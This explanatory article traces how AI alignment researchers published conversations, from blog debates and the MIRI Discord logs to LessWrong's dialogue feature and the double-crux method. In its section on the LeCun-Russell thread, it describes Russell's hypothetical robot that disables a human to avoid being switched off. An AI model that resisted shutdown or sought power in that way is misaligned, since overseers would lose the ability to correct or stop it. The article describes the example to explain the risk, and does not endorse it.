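# LessWrong Dialogues and the Publication of Written Conversations Between AI Alignment Researchers

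## What a LessWrong dialogue is and what it was meant to bring out

A LessWrong dialogue is a post that two or more invited people write together, turn by turn, each under their own name or username. The online forum LessWrong opened the format to all its users in October 2023. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make very powerful AI systems follow human values, were among the first to try it. They had published written conversations before, most prominently a set that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group, released in 2021.

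### Why alignment researchers argue on a forum

The people who run LessWrong describe it as a forum and community for improving human reasoning and decision-making. Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit behind it, also runs the AI Alignment Forum, a smaller site for specialists that opened in 2018 and shares LessWrong's database. According to that site's FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* (2021), only about 50 to 100 members could post there without review. Others could submit work for review or publish it on LessWrong, and Alignment Forum members could promote pieces there if they thought them good enough.

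In its December 2025 fundraising post, Lightcone Infrastructure recalls that learning the field from public material in 2017 was close to impossible, or took more than 200 hours. The core ideas passed through personal conversations with a few people, mostly around MIRI and the researcher Paul Christiano. Lightcone built the Alignment Forum to get those ideas into writing, and estimates that by 2020 a reader could find a way into the field in 20 to 30 hours. Lightcone was assessing its own work while asking for donations, but its description of 2017 is relevant here because much of the field's reasoning took place in conversations that most interested people could not join.

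Alignment researchers also write papers, which are good for reporting results, but much of their disagreement is about questions that come before any result, such as how hard the problem is, which dangers are real, and whether a given line of research addresses them at all. The Forum's FAQ calls the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that it has no agreed framework yet, and gives practical reasons for preferring a forum to a journal or conference. Publication is immediate, many readers share the work of rating quality, and anyone can link to anything. Its rule of thumb for contributors is that a thought worth raising with a colleague in the lab is worth posting.

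*An alignment journal* (2026), written by the team founding a peer-reviewed journal for the field, argues that online research forums are extremely fast but that deep expert review rarely reaches anything except the most popular work. The team has a rival venue to promote, but the complaint is plausible. It applies to arguments as much as to findings, since an essay can collect a hundred comments without one from the person best placed to object.

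Readers' votes give each post or comment a visible score, called karma. Users also build up karma from what they write, which makes their votes count for more. According to the voting guide by jimrandomh and other LessWrong users, an ordinary vote is worth one point from a newcomer and two from someone with 1,000 karma. A "strong" vote, which takes a longer click, is worth one point from a newcomer, ten from a user with 25,000 karma and at most sixteen. A score of 100 could therefore come from a hundred newcomers or from ten users with 25,000 karma casting strong votes. Karma is a fair guide to what regular users liked, but a poor guide to how many people read something, and it doesn't measure whether an argument made progress.

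### Posts, comment sections and dialogues

The launch post, *Announcing Dialogues* (2023), distinguishes three kinds of writing on LessWrong by who takes part. A post is a monologue addressed to any reader. In a comment section, anyone can talk to anyone else. In a dialogue, a few invited people talk to each other. Readers can comment below a published dialogue but cannot write in it.

An essayist has to guess what objections readers will raise. Commenters raise real objections, but they may hold many different positions, and none has committed to replying again. In a dialogue, the objections come from a known person with a known view who has agreed to take part.

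*Announcing Dialogues* suggests, as a reason for the feature, that explaining yourself to the person you are talking with feels easier than writing an explanation for a general audience. This seems right, because a partner's questions show you how much to explain and which doubts to answer, which you would otherwise have to decide alone. The text editor helps by letting participants see each other's replies as they are written.

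The author also hoped readers would get "rich nuance" of a kind the author normally found only by overhearing people talk in person. The dialogues were meant to produce in-depth public explanations of people's "world-models", the general pictures of how things work from which their separate opinions follow. Lightcone had wanted essays to replace private conversations, and the dialogues would, in a sense, bring those conversations back in public.

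Some early readers saw less novelty in the format. One commenter thought it resembled a chat on a messaging app such as Discord or Telegram, with the intention of publishing it later. That describes the mechanics reasonably well, but the launch post's claims are about what people will bother to write when they have a partner and expect an audience. Those claims could be true even if the software is ordinary.

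In the announcement, the LessWrong team did not promise that dialogues would settle disagreements. The team had run only about ten by then, and the five it linked to varied in kind. One was an interview with Joseph Bloom about choosing alignment over biology, and an interview can be excellent without any disagreement. In another, six people discussed Thomas Kwa's experience of research at MIRI.

In the comments, Oliver Habryka of Lightcone applied a stricter standard. He wanted to debate someone about the researcher Quintin Pope's critiques of certain arguments for AI risk. Habryka wrote that the critiques made some valid local points but did not really engage with "any of my cruxes".

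### Cruxes and double cruxes

A crux is a claim on which a person's view depends, so they would change the view if they changed their mind about the claim. A double crux is a crux for both sides of a disagreement. "Double crux" is also the name of a technique for finding such claims, which LessWrong's *Double-Crux* page credits to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), an organisation that runs workshops on reasoning.

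Suppose Ana and Ben sit on the board of a small fund, and a training course for would-be alignment researchers has asked for money to run a second time. Ana wants to fund it and Ben does not. In *The Basic Double Crux pattern*, Eli Tyre (2020) breaks the search for a double crux into four moves, which are easiest to follow when a third person asks the questions.

1. *Check that you have understood the first person's point.* Ana talks for ten minutes about talent, momentum and good teachers. The questioner boils this down, and Ana agrees with the result: she thinks at least ten of last year's thirty students now work on alignment.
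2. *Check whether the point is a crux for that person.* If only two of the thirty had gone into the field, would Ana still want to pay? She would not.
3. *Ask whether the other person believes it.* Ben does not. His guess is two or three.
4. *Check whether it is a crux for the other person as well.* If the true number were ten, would Ben pay? He would.

The claim about last year's students is a double crux, and somebody can settle it by writing to thirty people. If Ben had answered no to the last question because he thought the field had too few mentors for the newcomers it already has, the claim would have been a crux only for Ana. The questioner would then have started again from Ben's claim about mentors.

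Duncan Sabien (2017), in *Double Crux*, states the structure more formally. Call the disputed conclusion *A* (the fund should pay) and the claim underneath it *B* (at least ten students went into the field). Ana believes both and Ben believes neither. Learning that *B* is false would be enough to make Ana give up *A*, and learning that *B* is true would be enough to make Ben accept it. So the two of them already agree on something:

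- if *B*, then *A*;
- if not *B*, then not *A*.

Sabien counts this as success even before anyone checks *B*, because the two now agree on what the answer depends on. If *B* is too vague to check, they can repeat the search for a claim that *B* itself depends on.

People do not normally argue like this. Sabien's explanation is that someone who wants to win has a motive to hide the structure of their own beliefs. A later version of *Double Crux* (2022), in CFAR's handbook, describes a debater who hides the real crux in a list of eleven supporting points, hoping that the opponent will waste time refuting the other ten. The opponent spends most of their effort guessing which point is the crux, although the debater could have told them.

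A claim can pass Tyre's four checks and still not be worth finding. Mark, who had practised the pattern in one of Tyre's sessions, reported a conversation about whether advertising does more harm than good. The double crux was how bad the bad parts of advertising are. Both parties would have changed their minds over it, but it only restated the original dispute.

Another commenter on *The Basic Double Crux pattern* pointed out that a claim can be a crux without being the reason for the view. Ana might have liked the course first and come to believe in its results because she liked it. Bad news about the students would then make her less confident in the course, even though it wouldn't affect her original reason for liking it. Anyone reading an argument to learn why a person holds a view needs to consider that a crux may be the reason for the view or a belief that followed from it.

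There is little evidence that the technique works. Sabien's handbook chapter describes it as based on informal theories of social interaction, with some preliminary success but no formal study. It is also slow enough that Tyre prefers to set aside at least four hours for a real disagreement. Most of that time is spent dealing with defensiveness and translating one person's terms into the other's.

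Publication adds another difficulty. A trainer in the method replied to Tyre's post that people in public resist admitting that one claim is a crux for another, because a casual observer may hear the admission as an endorsement. If Ben grants in print that ten successful students would change his mind, someone may quote him as half in favour of the course. Seven months after dialogues launched, *Can we build a better Public Doublecrux?* (Raemon, 2024) still treated the public version as an unsolved problem of product development. Raemon, a member of the LessWrong team, was planning live events, where an audience and personal charisma matter more than in text. A written dialogue reduces some of that pressure, but its participants know from the start that strangers may read it.

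A commenter on *Announcing Dialogues* argued that most disagreements have a root cause and that a single chain of replies is a bad way to reach it. One person makes several points, the other has to expand on each, and soon both are summarising or ignoring points to keep their replies short. The commenter proposed letting conversations split into branches. Others liked the idea, though one doubted that any interface for it would beat a flat thread with good quoting. The concern is sound even if branching would not solve it, because a point dropped to save space may be the crux of the disagreement.

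### Real and fictional dialogues

"Dialogue" has an older meaning on LessWrong. The site's *Dialogue (format)* tag page defines it as a fictional conversation between characters who hold different viewpoints, and most posts under the tag fit that definition. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote several of them, from "The Rocket Alignment Problem" (2018) to "On Fleshling Safety" (2025), a debate between two invented characters, Klurl and Trapaucius. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes labelled a 2025 piece on scheming AI a "self-dialogue". The tag also includes a few real exchanges, including "Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss interpretability", from the month the new dialogue feature launched. Because the tag mixes the two kinds, the number of posts under it doesn't measure how popular the feature was.

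A fictional dialogue also proves less about a disagreement than a real one, because one author writes both sides. The sceptic raises only objections that the author thought of, and accepts a crux whenever the author finds it convenient. The result is often clearer than a real exchange, since nobody wanders off or misunderstands. But if Ana had invented Ben, he could have brought up the shortage of mentors only if she had already thought of it. A real partner can reject a proposed crux, which tells readers something about the disagreement that a single author could not have supplied.

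### Two tests

One test of the feature is whether dialogues exposed cruxes more clearly than essays and comment replies on the same disputes, if they exposed them at all. A dialogue passes if a reader can identify a claim in it that both participants say would change their minds, and that is narrower or easier to check than the question they started with. If only one participant says so, the claim is a single crux, which still has some value. Courtesy, length and high karma do not count. The test does not apply to interviews, since they were never disagreements.

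The other test is whether people used the format once anyone could. The format is demanding because two people with something to disagree about must both find the time and be willing to let strangers read the result. The LessWrong team had got about ten dialogues written before the launch, and team members took part in several of them.

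## How researchers published conversations before dialogues

Before LessWrong had a dialogue tool, researchers who wanted to publish an argument between them had to use something built for another purpose, such as a blog, a Facebook thread or a chat server. Where they held it affected how long each turn was, who could interrupt, and how much work it took to make the result readable.

### Alternating blog posts

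In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on their joint blog, *Overcoming Bias*, about whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, which was nicknamed "foom". According to the LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, they also discussed the prospect of copying a human brain into software and the need for a theory of how to make an AI friendly to people. They replied to each other in full blog posts, and James Miller and Carl Shulman added guest posts.

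This needed no new software, and it let both of them build an argument over several pages. MIRI later collected the posts in a free book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* (2013), which is long, with 62 chapters and a postscript that starts on page 419. MIRI's announcement mentions comments by Hanson and Yudkowsky but none by other readers, so anyone who wants to read the audience's objections has to go back to the blog.

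According to the Alignment Forum's page on the debate, Luke Muehlhauser, then head of MIRI, asked Kaj Sotala in spring 2012 to summarise and analyse the exchange. Sotala had a draft that November, four years after the posts, and the final version takes up 57 pages of the book. The debaters may well have stated their cruxes somewhere, but few readers will find them in an exchange that takes this many pages to summarise.

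The newsletter company Substack has promoted a similar pace. *Introducing Substack Letters* invited pairs of writers to publish letters to each other, on the grounds that letter writers have days or weeks to respond, while people debating on a podcast have seconds. Early subjects included cancel culture and Europe's strategy in Ukraine. One of the first correspondents also hoped that the two writers would gain some of each other's readers, a good reason to correspond, though it has little to do with resolving a disagreement.

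Having days to reflect between letters helps with a long argument but slows down a short question. Eli Tyre's method for finding a double crux has four steps, each needing at least a question and an answer, so it would take at least eight weeks at one letter a week.

### Transcripts and notes

Hanson and Yudkowsky also debated in person, in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, and the transcript fills about 60 pages of the same book. Speech is quick and allows interruptions, but someone else has to transcribe it. When Oliver Habryka gave a long podcast interview in early 2023, the transcriber labeled each turn with the speaker's name, divided the text under timestamped headings, and put altered words in square brackets. The transcriber also added timestamps to phrases that were hard to make out, so that readers could check them against the recording. Habryka argued in the interview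 that a written version of a spoken explanation loses the hand gestures, the whiteboard and the tone of voice, but that what remains usually makes a pretty good essay.

Notes are shorter than transcripts but leave out more of the conversation. MIRI's *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, an index page, uses three points to summarize a discussion with Yudkowsky about what could still be done: the field had made almost no progress on alignment, success would need some surprise that he could not predict, and certain preparations would help in many of the possible cases. Readers learn what Yudkowsky thought, but not who pushed back or whether any objection changed his mind. MIRI sensibly links to the full text as well.

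### A Facebook thread with LeCun and Russell

In September 2019, the AI researcher Yann LeCun posted on Facebook "Don't Fear the Terminator", an article he had written with the neuroscientist Tony Zador for *Scientific American*. They argued that intelligence does not come with a drive to dominate. Several prominent researchers debated this claim in the comments, and Ben Pace of the LessWrong team copied the exchange to the AI Alignment Forum as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019).

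Instrumental convergence is the idea that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to gain power and avoid shutdown, because both would help it achieve the goal. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, illustrated it with a toy model. A robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. If the chance of being switched off is *p* and the reward is 1, a robot that ignores the button can expect 1 − *p*, and a robot that presses it can expect 1. Pressing the button is therefore the best plan for any *p* above zero, although the robot has no built-in survival instinct.

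Zador objected that attacking people is risky because they retaliate. In the model, this amounts to adding a penalty *c* for pressing the button, so that pressing it is worthwhile only when *c* is smaller than *p*. LeCun mainly replied that only a very stupid designer would leave safeguards out of a powerful machine's objective, and that people could add new terms to it when problems appeared. Russell answered that people give machines the wrong objectives all the time, and pointed to social media systems that maximise clicks.

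The participants disagreed about whether real designers would get the objective right in time, not about Russell's arithmetic, but it took them a while to say so. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, helped by summarising both sides. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk. LeCun later listed four points on which he thought they agreed, including that nobody can foresee every effect of a fixed set of incentives. He wrote that perhaps they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system that was powerful enough to threaten humanity's existence and had a bad objective nobody could change.

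That claim is a good candidate for a crux and is much narrower than the question they started with. Bengio replied that mistakes by more powerful agents do more damage and leave less time for correction. Pace's copy ends there, and Russell never says whether LeCun has found the right claim. The participants in the Facebook discussion had not agreed to continue until it was finished.

Pace corrected typos, improved the formatting and offered to make changes for anyone he had quoted. He put a name before each comment and sorted the comments under two headings, but left out the times. His copy also keeps a problem from the original thread, where LeCun wrote that he could not tell whether a sharp reply from Russell was meant for him or for Zador.

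One reader thanked Pace for the repost because "a Facebook thread is a terrible format for a public debate". *Review of debate on instrumental convergence between LeCun*, written when LessWrong users were choosing the best posts of 2019, is more critical. The reviewer, who had spent the summer of 2019 trying to prove theorems about instrumental convergence, thought that few people had changed their minds and that the participants had missed the real question. In the reviewer's view, they should have estimated how likely seeking power is to be the best plan, given an environment and the range of goals an AI might have. The toy model supports this criticism, because the answer depends on how often *c* is smaller than *p*. Zador guessed that it almost never is, and nobody worked through the question with him.

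### The 2021 MIRI conversations

Two years later MIRI organized conversations that, unlike the Facebook thread, had a moderator, set times and participants who had agreed beforehand to argue. From September to November 2021, its researchers held these typed conversations on Discord with people from other groups. Yudkowsky was the main speaker for MIRI. He first discussed with Richard Ngo how hard alignment is, while Nate Soares of MIRI moderated. He then argued with Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra about whether AI would advance gradually or by sudden jumps, and with Rohin Shah about why an AI's abilities might carry over to new situations more readily than its good behaviour. Carl Shulman, Holden Karnofsky, Beth Barnes and Jaan Tallinn also took part.

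MIRI calls the published logs "deliberately highly unedited and raw". According to Rob Bensinger's *2021 MIRI Conversations*, Bensinger edited and posted them, and Matthew Graves helped with much of the formatting. According to the opening of the first log, *Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty* (2021), the editors corrected typos and a handful of confusing sentences, added paragraph breaks, figures and links, and removed nothing of substance except the names of people who preferred to stay anonymous.

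Each message in the logs starts with the writer's surname and the time. One colour marks the two main speakers, and others mark chat by anyone else, passages from Google Docs and comments in the margins of those documents. The colour key in the last log, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (March 2022), also includes emails and follow-ups.

Participants sometimes typed at the same time, so the editors moved or merged some messages and printed extra timestamps to show it. At 11:32, for example, Ngo asked a question while Yudkowsky was still typing an answer. The log prints the question below Yudkowsky's whole answer, but the answer has a second timestamp of 11:33, so readers can work out the original order.

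#### How Ngo and Yudkowsky nearly found a double crux

The first conversation took place on 5 September and lasted more than three and a half hours, including a break. Yudkowsky began by claiming that only a few groups would have artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a person's, for the first three months to two years after somebody could build it. He thought one of those groups would have to use its AGI for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop everyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world. His stock example was building tiny self-replicating machines that melt all the world's graphics processors. He used it to show how powerful the act would have to be, not as a recommendation.

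At 11:14 Ngo suggested a gentler pivotal act, in which the AI makes progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky replied that an AI able to do this would already be extremely dangerous, so it would make more sense to do something less demanding first. At 11:16 Ngo wrote, "Okay, this seems like a crux on my end."

Ngo then tried to find out whether Yudkowsky's view depended on something similar. He thought people might build AIs that understand the world much better than humans do but are much less "agentic", roughly meaning less given to pursuing goals of their own, and he asked whether this was a crux for Yudkowsky. In a reply of three long paragraphs, Yudkowsky wrote that discovering such AIs were possible would contradict his present model of intelligence. He compared the idea to a system that drives red cars very well but cannot drive blue ones. He did not say whether the discovery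 would change his mind about how hard alignment is.

In his next message, he wrote that if an AI that only proved theorems could perform a pivotal act, building one would "immediately trump everything else" as a line of research. But he could not think of a pivotal act that would need only theorems.

After the break, Soares reworded the question as whether an AI capable of a pivotal act would, by default, be using its outputs to steer the future. He asked Ngo and Yudkowsky if they agreed that this was a crux, but also asked them not to get sidetracked answering him. Yudkowsky's next message was about something else, but Ngo answered that it was a crux for the specific act of doing better alignment research, and maybe for some other pivotal acts, but not for all of them.

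At 14:08, nearly three hours after Ngo had named his crux, Yudkowsky named one too. He wrote that many people are optimistic because they suppose that less dangerous uses of an AGI could save the world, and he called this "a big ol' crux of mine". Ngo had already admitted that his intuitions about pivotal acts were not very specific, and Yudkowsky had suggested keeping to one line of discussion "for publishability reasons". They moved on to whether an AI could have obedience as its goal.

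The two statements are very close. Both men's views seem to depend on whether any task would prevent the catastrophe without requiring an AI to do the kind of thinking that makes it dangerous. Nobody in the log writes this down and asks both of them to confirm it, so it is not quite a double crux. At the end of the session, Ngo said he should think about which pivotal acts he would be willing to defend, which is what the question required.

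A moderator could probably have got them there. Soares had the right idea at 12:57 and was too polite to insist on an answer.

#### What the format hid

Before publication, Yudkowsky added a note about a different problem. He had arrived with guesses about where Ngo would get stuck, while Ngo had arrived with questions. On rereading the log, Yudkowsky thought this made him look evasive. He suggested it would have looked better if both had stated their positions first or if he had only answered questions. Ngo seems to have noticed the imbalance too. Three weeks after the first conversation, he wrote up his own case in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, explaining that he had spent much of the debate probing Yudkowsky's views.

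Yudkowsky also asked readers not to summarise him with phrases like "Eliezer's main reply is" but to write "Eliezer replied that", because what he says in a conversation depends on what the other person finds hard to accept. This limits what readers can learn from a published conversation. In the log, they can see which arguments Yudkowsky thought Ngo needed, but those may not be Yudkowsky's own reasons for believing his conclusion.

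The written summaries worked better than this might suggest, because Yudkowsky could correct them. On 8 September, Ngo drafted a summary in which Yudkowsky claimed that alignment techniques "will not be good enough". Yudkowsky objected that this amounted to "lying down and dying". Ngo reworded it, but Yudkowsky again objected to the word "will", because he was describing where things were heading if people carried on as they were. On 10 September, they agreed to add "on our current trajectory". The published log includes the corrections. Essayists who summarise an opponent rarely get such corrections before publication.

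All this made the logs long and untidy. Issawiki's *Late 2021 MIRI conversations*, one reader's notes, describes the second Ngo log as jumping between many topics, some about AI and others about how people should reason about AI.

The logs contained claims that readers could test. In the first conversation, Yudkowsky recalled his 2008 dispute with Hanson and claimed to have won it. He wrote that Hanson had expected AI to need separate training in many specific domains, and so had not thought that something like GPT-3, OpenAI's general-purpose language model of 2020, should exist. Ngo agreed that GPT-3 was evidence for Yudkowsky's position over Hanson's. Hanson was not in the conversation to say whether this account of his prediction was fair.

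Christiano and Yudkowsky did better by writing down numbers. A reader had commented that Yudkowsky's remark about AI and the International Mathematical Olympiad would make a great bet. Christiano (2022) restated the resulting forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Christiano gave a probability of less than 8%, and Yudkowsky more than 16%, that an AI would be able to win a gold medal at one of the olympiads from 2022 to 2025. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in 2025. Because Yudkowsky had given this at least twice the probability Christiano had, the result is useful but modest evidence for his side of their larger disagreement. The clearest test of that disagreement came from a comment thread prompted by a published conversation.

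### From Discord to a debate feature

The participants were still improvising a year later. *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals* (2023) is a follow-up chat between Yudkowsky and the blogger Scott Alexander. Near the start, Yudkowsky admits they have been "very much winging it", and Alexander says he assumes both of them can edit the log before its release.

In the podcast interview, released in February 2023, Habryka told the host, Daniel Filan, that he had wanted to build a debate feature for years, modeled on the Hanson–Yudkowsky exchange and the MIRI conversations. Anyone who wanted to copy MIRI had to set up a Discord server, find a moderator, agree on a time and explain to several people how Discord worked. Somebody then had to spend another two or three hours editing the log and converting it into tables that the LessWrong editor would accept. Habryka wanted to replace these steps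 with a button and an invitation.

Filan pointed out that two people could already argue at length in a comment section. Habryka's main answer was that he wanted replies nobody could vote on. When karma is at stake, he said, people who seem to be replying to each other are really addressing the internet, like presidential candidates who have no interest in changing each other's minds.

Habryka also wanted people to discuss FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had funded a good deal of AI safety work. It had collapsed a few months earlier, and he wanted the people involved to talk about what to learn from it. Anyone who wrote an essay about FTX could expect many angry comments from strangers. He thought a conversation with one person whose good faith they trusted would be much less stressful.

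Habryka did not want the software to impose a structure on the argument. People had often proposed argument maps, diagrams that connect each claim to the claims for and against it, but he thought that many points could not fit into one. The essay was the only format he knew that could express almost anything. A chain of free-form replies is just as flexible, but it doesn't prompt anyone to state a crux.

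Ruby (2023), another member of the LessWrong team, announced the result on 1 April in *[New LW Feature] "Debates"*. Ruby cited the MIRI conversations as the inspiration and described getting them into the LessWrong editor as "a laborious process". Participants could write and edit in private before publishing, or write live while readers commented on individual replies. The front page would show how many replies had appeared since a reader's last visit. The team would set up a few debates itself to begin with.

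The first debaters were two chatbots, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude+. Ruby had them discuss AI safety via debate, a proposal in which AIs argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. He assigned Claude+ the optimistic side. Four minutes after its opening argument, Claude+ replied that GPT-4's arguments were "very persuasive" and agreed that the method could not work alone. Ruby found this "kind of suspicious" and changed the subject. Later turns included a sea shanty, a rap battle, an apocalypse caused by pineapples, and wedding vows.

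A reader who tried other debates with GPT-4 reported that they ended with one side saying "A, nevertheless B" and the other saying "B, nevertheless A". Debaters with assigned positions, such as Claude+, which got its opinion from Ruby's instructions, will tend to do this because their opinions do not rest on any cruxes. The chatbots had been looking for loopholes in Claude's "constitution", the written principles that Anthropic used in training it. The most useful correction came from a human reader, whose comment Ruby pasted into the debate under the name "Dr. Fish". The reader explained that the constitution was meant to improve an AI's values during training, and that closing loopholes in the wording might make no difference if the AI already had bad goals.

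The debate feature launched on 1 April, so many readers could not tell whether it was real. One was excited about it, then disappointed on noticing the date. Another was shocked to find a working "Subscribe to debate" option in the menu. A joke post, *A confession about the LessWrong team*, probably added to the confusion. It claimed that GPT-4 and a coding assistant were secretly running LessWrong, and that the debate feature was "100% real" because AIs had made it in about a minute. One commenter guessed correctly that the team had launched a real feature on April Fools' Day to mess with people.

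### Why "debates" became "dialogues"

Another reader objected to the feature. The reader wrote that LessWrong tells people in its comment box to explain rather than persuade, and that a debate encourages the opposite. In this reader's view, debate divides people into camps, makes them want to win, and leads the audience to confuse winning with being right. The reader thought a comment thread would do the same job without these problems. The reader also suspected that people were excited mainly because the feature was new, and asked whether the conversations would be any better once it was "just one other extra thing" on the site.

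Habryka agreed about the word. He had in mind a public conversation on a fairly clear topic, which all the participants had signed up for in advance. Nobody could vote on individual replies, so it would not become a popularity contest. People could also trust each other more because they knew who would be taking part. "Debate" suggested a contest for the audience's approval, and he wrote that the feature was meant to reduce that. He had considered "conversations", but found it confusing.

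He answers the worry about camps better than he does the comparison to comment threads. Removing votes takes away one reward for trying to please the audience, but two people who write in public under their own names still have reputations to protect. The objector partly conceded, admitting to a focus on the framing more than the mechanism, but still thought the framing mattered enough to change the name.

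At least one commenter defended debate itself, arguing that competition motivates people to look for evidence on both sides. This commenter wanted to assign the sides at random so that participants wouldn't become too attached to winning. That might work as an exercise, but it would defeat the purpose of finding cruxes, since neither person would be defending what they believed.

The name "dialogue" quickly won support. One commenter argued that holding a debate with a dialogue feature would feel more natural than holding a dialogue with a debate feature, and that people could then set their own rules for each conversation. Someone else wanted labels to distinguish dialogues meant as collaboration, debate or explanation. LessWrong used the one name for all three when it opened the feature to everyone in October, so readers had to work out for themselves whether the participants disagreed.

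## Finding a partner and a question

MIRI chose the speakers for its conversations, but LessWrong users who wanted to start a dialogue had to find their own partner and topic. The LessWrong team counted both among the hard steps, and in the first two months after launch it tried a request thread, a private form, a poll and a matching page.

### Habryka's advice

Habryka's recommendations in *Announcing Dialogues* were guesses based on a handful of examples. He suggested starting with a topic you are already curious about, such as an alignment proposal that seems promising. He then suggested thinking of a friend, colleague or author you would be excited to discuss it with, and sending them a private message to ask if they are interested. Ideally they would also agree to publish the result, because many people will spend hours on a conversation only if others can read it.

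If you know the other person well, Habryka would open the dialogue by summarising a past disagreement or some thinking you have already done on the topic. Otherwise, he would begin with questions.

Opening with a past disagreement is better for finding a crux, because it gives both people a disputed claim to work on. Opening with questions is more polite to a stranger but can easily turn the dialogue into an interview, which is roughly what happened between Ngo and Yudkowsky in 2021. Anyone who opens with questions should probably state their own position soon afterwards.

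### The request thread

The launch post had a comment thread where people without a partner could look for one. Users were to set a timer for a few minutes, list questions they wanted to discuss, post the list and wait for private messages. They could also message anyone whose list they liked. Those who preferred not to ask in public could fill in a form that only the LessWrong team would read, and the team would introduce two people if they seemed a good fit.

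Some users described the opponent they wanted. One asked for someone who thought human extinction was less than 50% likely if superhuman AGI arrived within 50 years, and also for someone who expected AGI to take at least 50 years. Another was mildly sceptical of nuclear power and wanted to see whether good arguments could change that view. This user offered to moderate if a stronger opponent of nuclear power also turned up.

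One list included proposed cruxes. Its author wanted to discuss alignment strategy, and thought the right strategy depended on how difficult alignment is, which in turn depended on how stable an AI's alignment would be. A partner could have started with stability and worked back to strategy.

Most requests were vaguer. People offered to talk about meditation, flying or the history of science, and several volunteered to interview others. Readers couldn't tell from these offers whether the two people would disagree. Occasionally a single line was enough to reveal a disagreement. When one user asked how evil a person ought to be and said their current answer was "zero", another offered to defend "not zero".

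Habryka posted six topics and was willing to spend five to ten hours on a dialogue with someone whose work he knew or who had written good posts or comments. In one topic, he doubted that experiments on large models had sped up alignment research. He thought progress over the previous two or three years had been no faster than before, and possibly slower. The many people who kept telling him otherwise were natural partners for that dialogue. The first topic on his list was much broader, and it led to a published dialogue within days.

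### From Habryka's offer to a published dialogue

Habryka offered to talk through "the basic case for AI X-risk", or existential risk, the danger of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. He wanted to go slowly and explain exactly how AI might cause such a disaster, without sending the other person to long chains of existing writing.

The user Max H replied that he might be interested, depending on what "basic" meant. He thought much recent discussion was a distraction because it concerned minds less capable than people. He saw the core argument as being that once something really smarter than humans exists, everyone dies soon after unless a lot has already gone right. He offered to explain why results about weaker minds were mostly irrelevant to this argument. He also thought a dialogue would work better if the participants' views were not too far apart at the start.

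Habryka liked the idea, promised an invitation and asked for an opening statement. Habryka and Max H (2023) published *Trying to deconfuse some core AI x-risk problems* on 17 October, with a short introduction explaining how Max H's comment led to it.

#### What Max H argued

One of Max H's main ideas was "Lawfulness", the degree to which a system embodies certain mathematical truths, such as those of logical deduction, probability theory, expected utility theory and decision theory. He argued that a system is capable exactly to the extent that it embodies these truths, whether or not anyone calls it an agent. The vocabulary comes from *planecrash*, a very long work of collaborative online fiction, so the conversation still relied partly on long explanations that already existed.

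The dialogue also covered coordination failures, in which people would all benefit from cooperating but fail to. Max H agreed that these were a huge problem and admitted he had no good ideas about them. He did suggest making people more Lawful, perhaps with a textbook or a course, and mentioned gene therapy to raise intelligence.

A reader objected that getting people to read the right words would not solve coordination. Another reader thought it might be enough to reach a few top thinkers who were not yet working on alignment. The first reader agreed that this was easier, but expected AI tools for alignment researchers to achieve more.

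#### Where the argument stopped

Max H had not proved that capable systems must be Lawful, and a reader asked for more rigour. The reader pointed to existing theorems that show, under precise assumptions, that optimal agents tend to seek power. To use them, Max H would have to show that optimal agents are Lawful and that Lawful agents are dangerous, at least in a toy model. One participant replied that this was among the most interesting directions and that they might pursue it.

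Max H conceded that he was "claiming (but not showing)" that ideal agents are as Lawful as possible. He found some support in coherence theorems, which prove that an agent whose preferences meet a few simple conditions behaves as if it were maximising expected utility. One condition is completeness, which means that, given any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. He challenged the reader to describe an agent that broke the conditions and had no simpler, more natural counterpart that met them.

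Max H took it as given that powerful agents are dangerous by default, unless they want exactly what you want them to want. He did not claim that Lawfulness always makes an agent dangerous. The reader asked him to define "powerful", in case the term relied on an unstated assumption such as complete preferences. Max H answered that an agent could have many large effects on the world, and that people would want only a small share of them. He thought anyone proposing a way to build a powerful mind should have to show that the result would be safe. The reader had no such proposal, but thought that people who had not sorted out their basic reasons for worry were "building on air".

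A second reader, who suggested where the real disagreement lay, believed that even weak information about an AI's likely goals makes the AI safe by default, because the learning process can supply most of the detail of human values.

This is a good candidate for a crux. Counting possible effects gives the chance of a bad one only if they are all about equally likely. Suppose people would welcome one effect in a million. If training gives that effect a 99% chance, the other 999,999 share the remaining 1%. But if training has almost no influence on what the AI wants, Max H's counting argument is alarming. The argument therefore depends on how strongly training shapes an AI's goals. Researchers can at least study this in existing systems, although Max H had said he expected little from evidence about weaker minds.

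Max H's reply to this reader addressed a narrower question, whether an agent with incomplete preferences could be safer. The reader had cited a design for an agent that would let people shut it down. Max H answered that anyone able to build such an agent could just as easily build one with complete preferences, and that even an agent with incomplete preferences would tend to get what it wanted. He didn't say whether evidence about training would change his mind, so the proposed crux was only the reader's.

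Max H preferred a partner with a similar outlook, which made sense for a conversation meant to clear up confusion. Such a partner was less useful for testing his premise that powerful agents are dangerous by default, and readers who challenged that premise had to do so in the comments.

### A poll of disagreements

Ben Pace's *Disagreements elicitation thread* (November 2023), also titled "Vote on Interesting Disagreements", used a poll to find disagreements before people looked for partners. Anyone could add a statement. Readers upvoted statements they wanted to read dialogues about, and separately marked whether they agreed. The best topics would have many upvotes and a fairly even split of opinion. Voters' names were visible, so anyone looking for a partner could see who disagreed with them.

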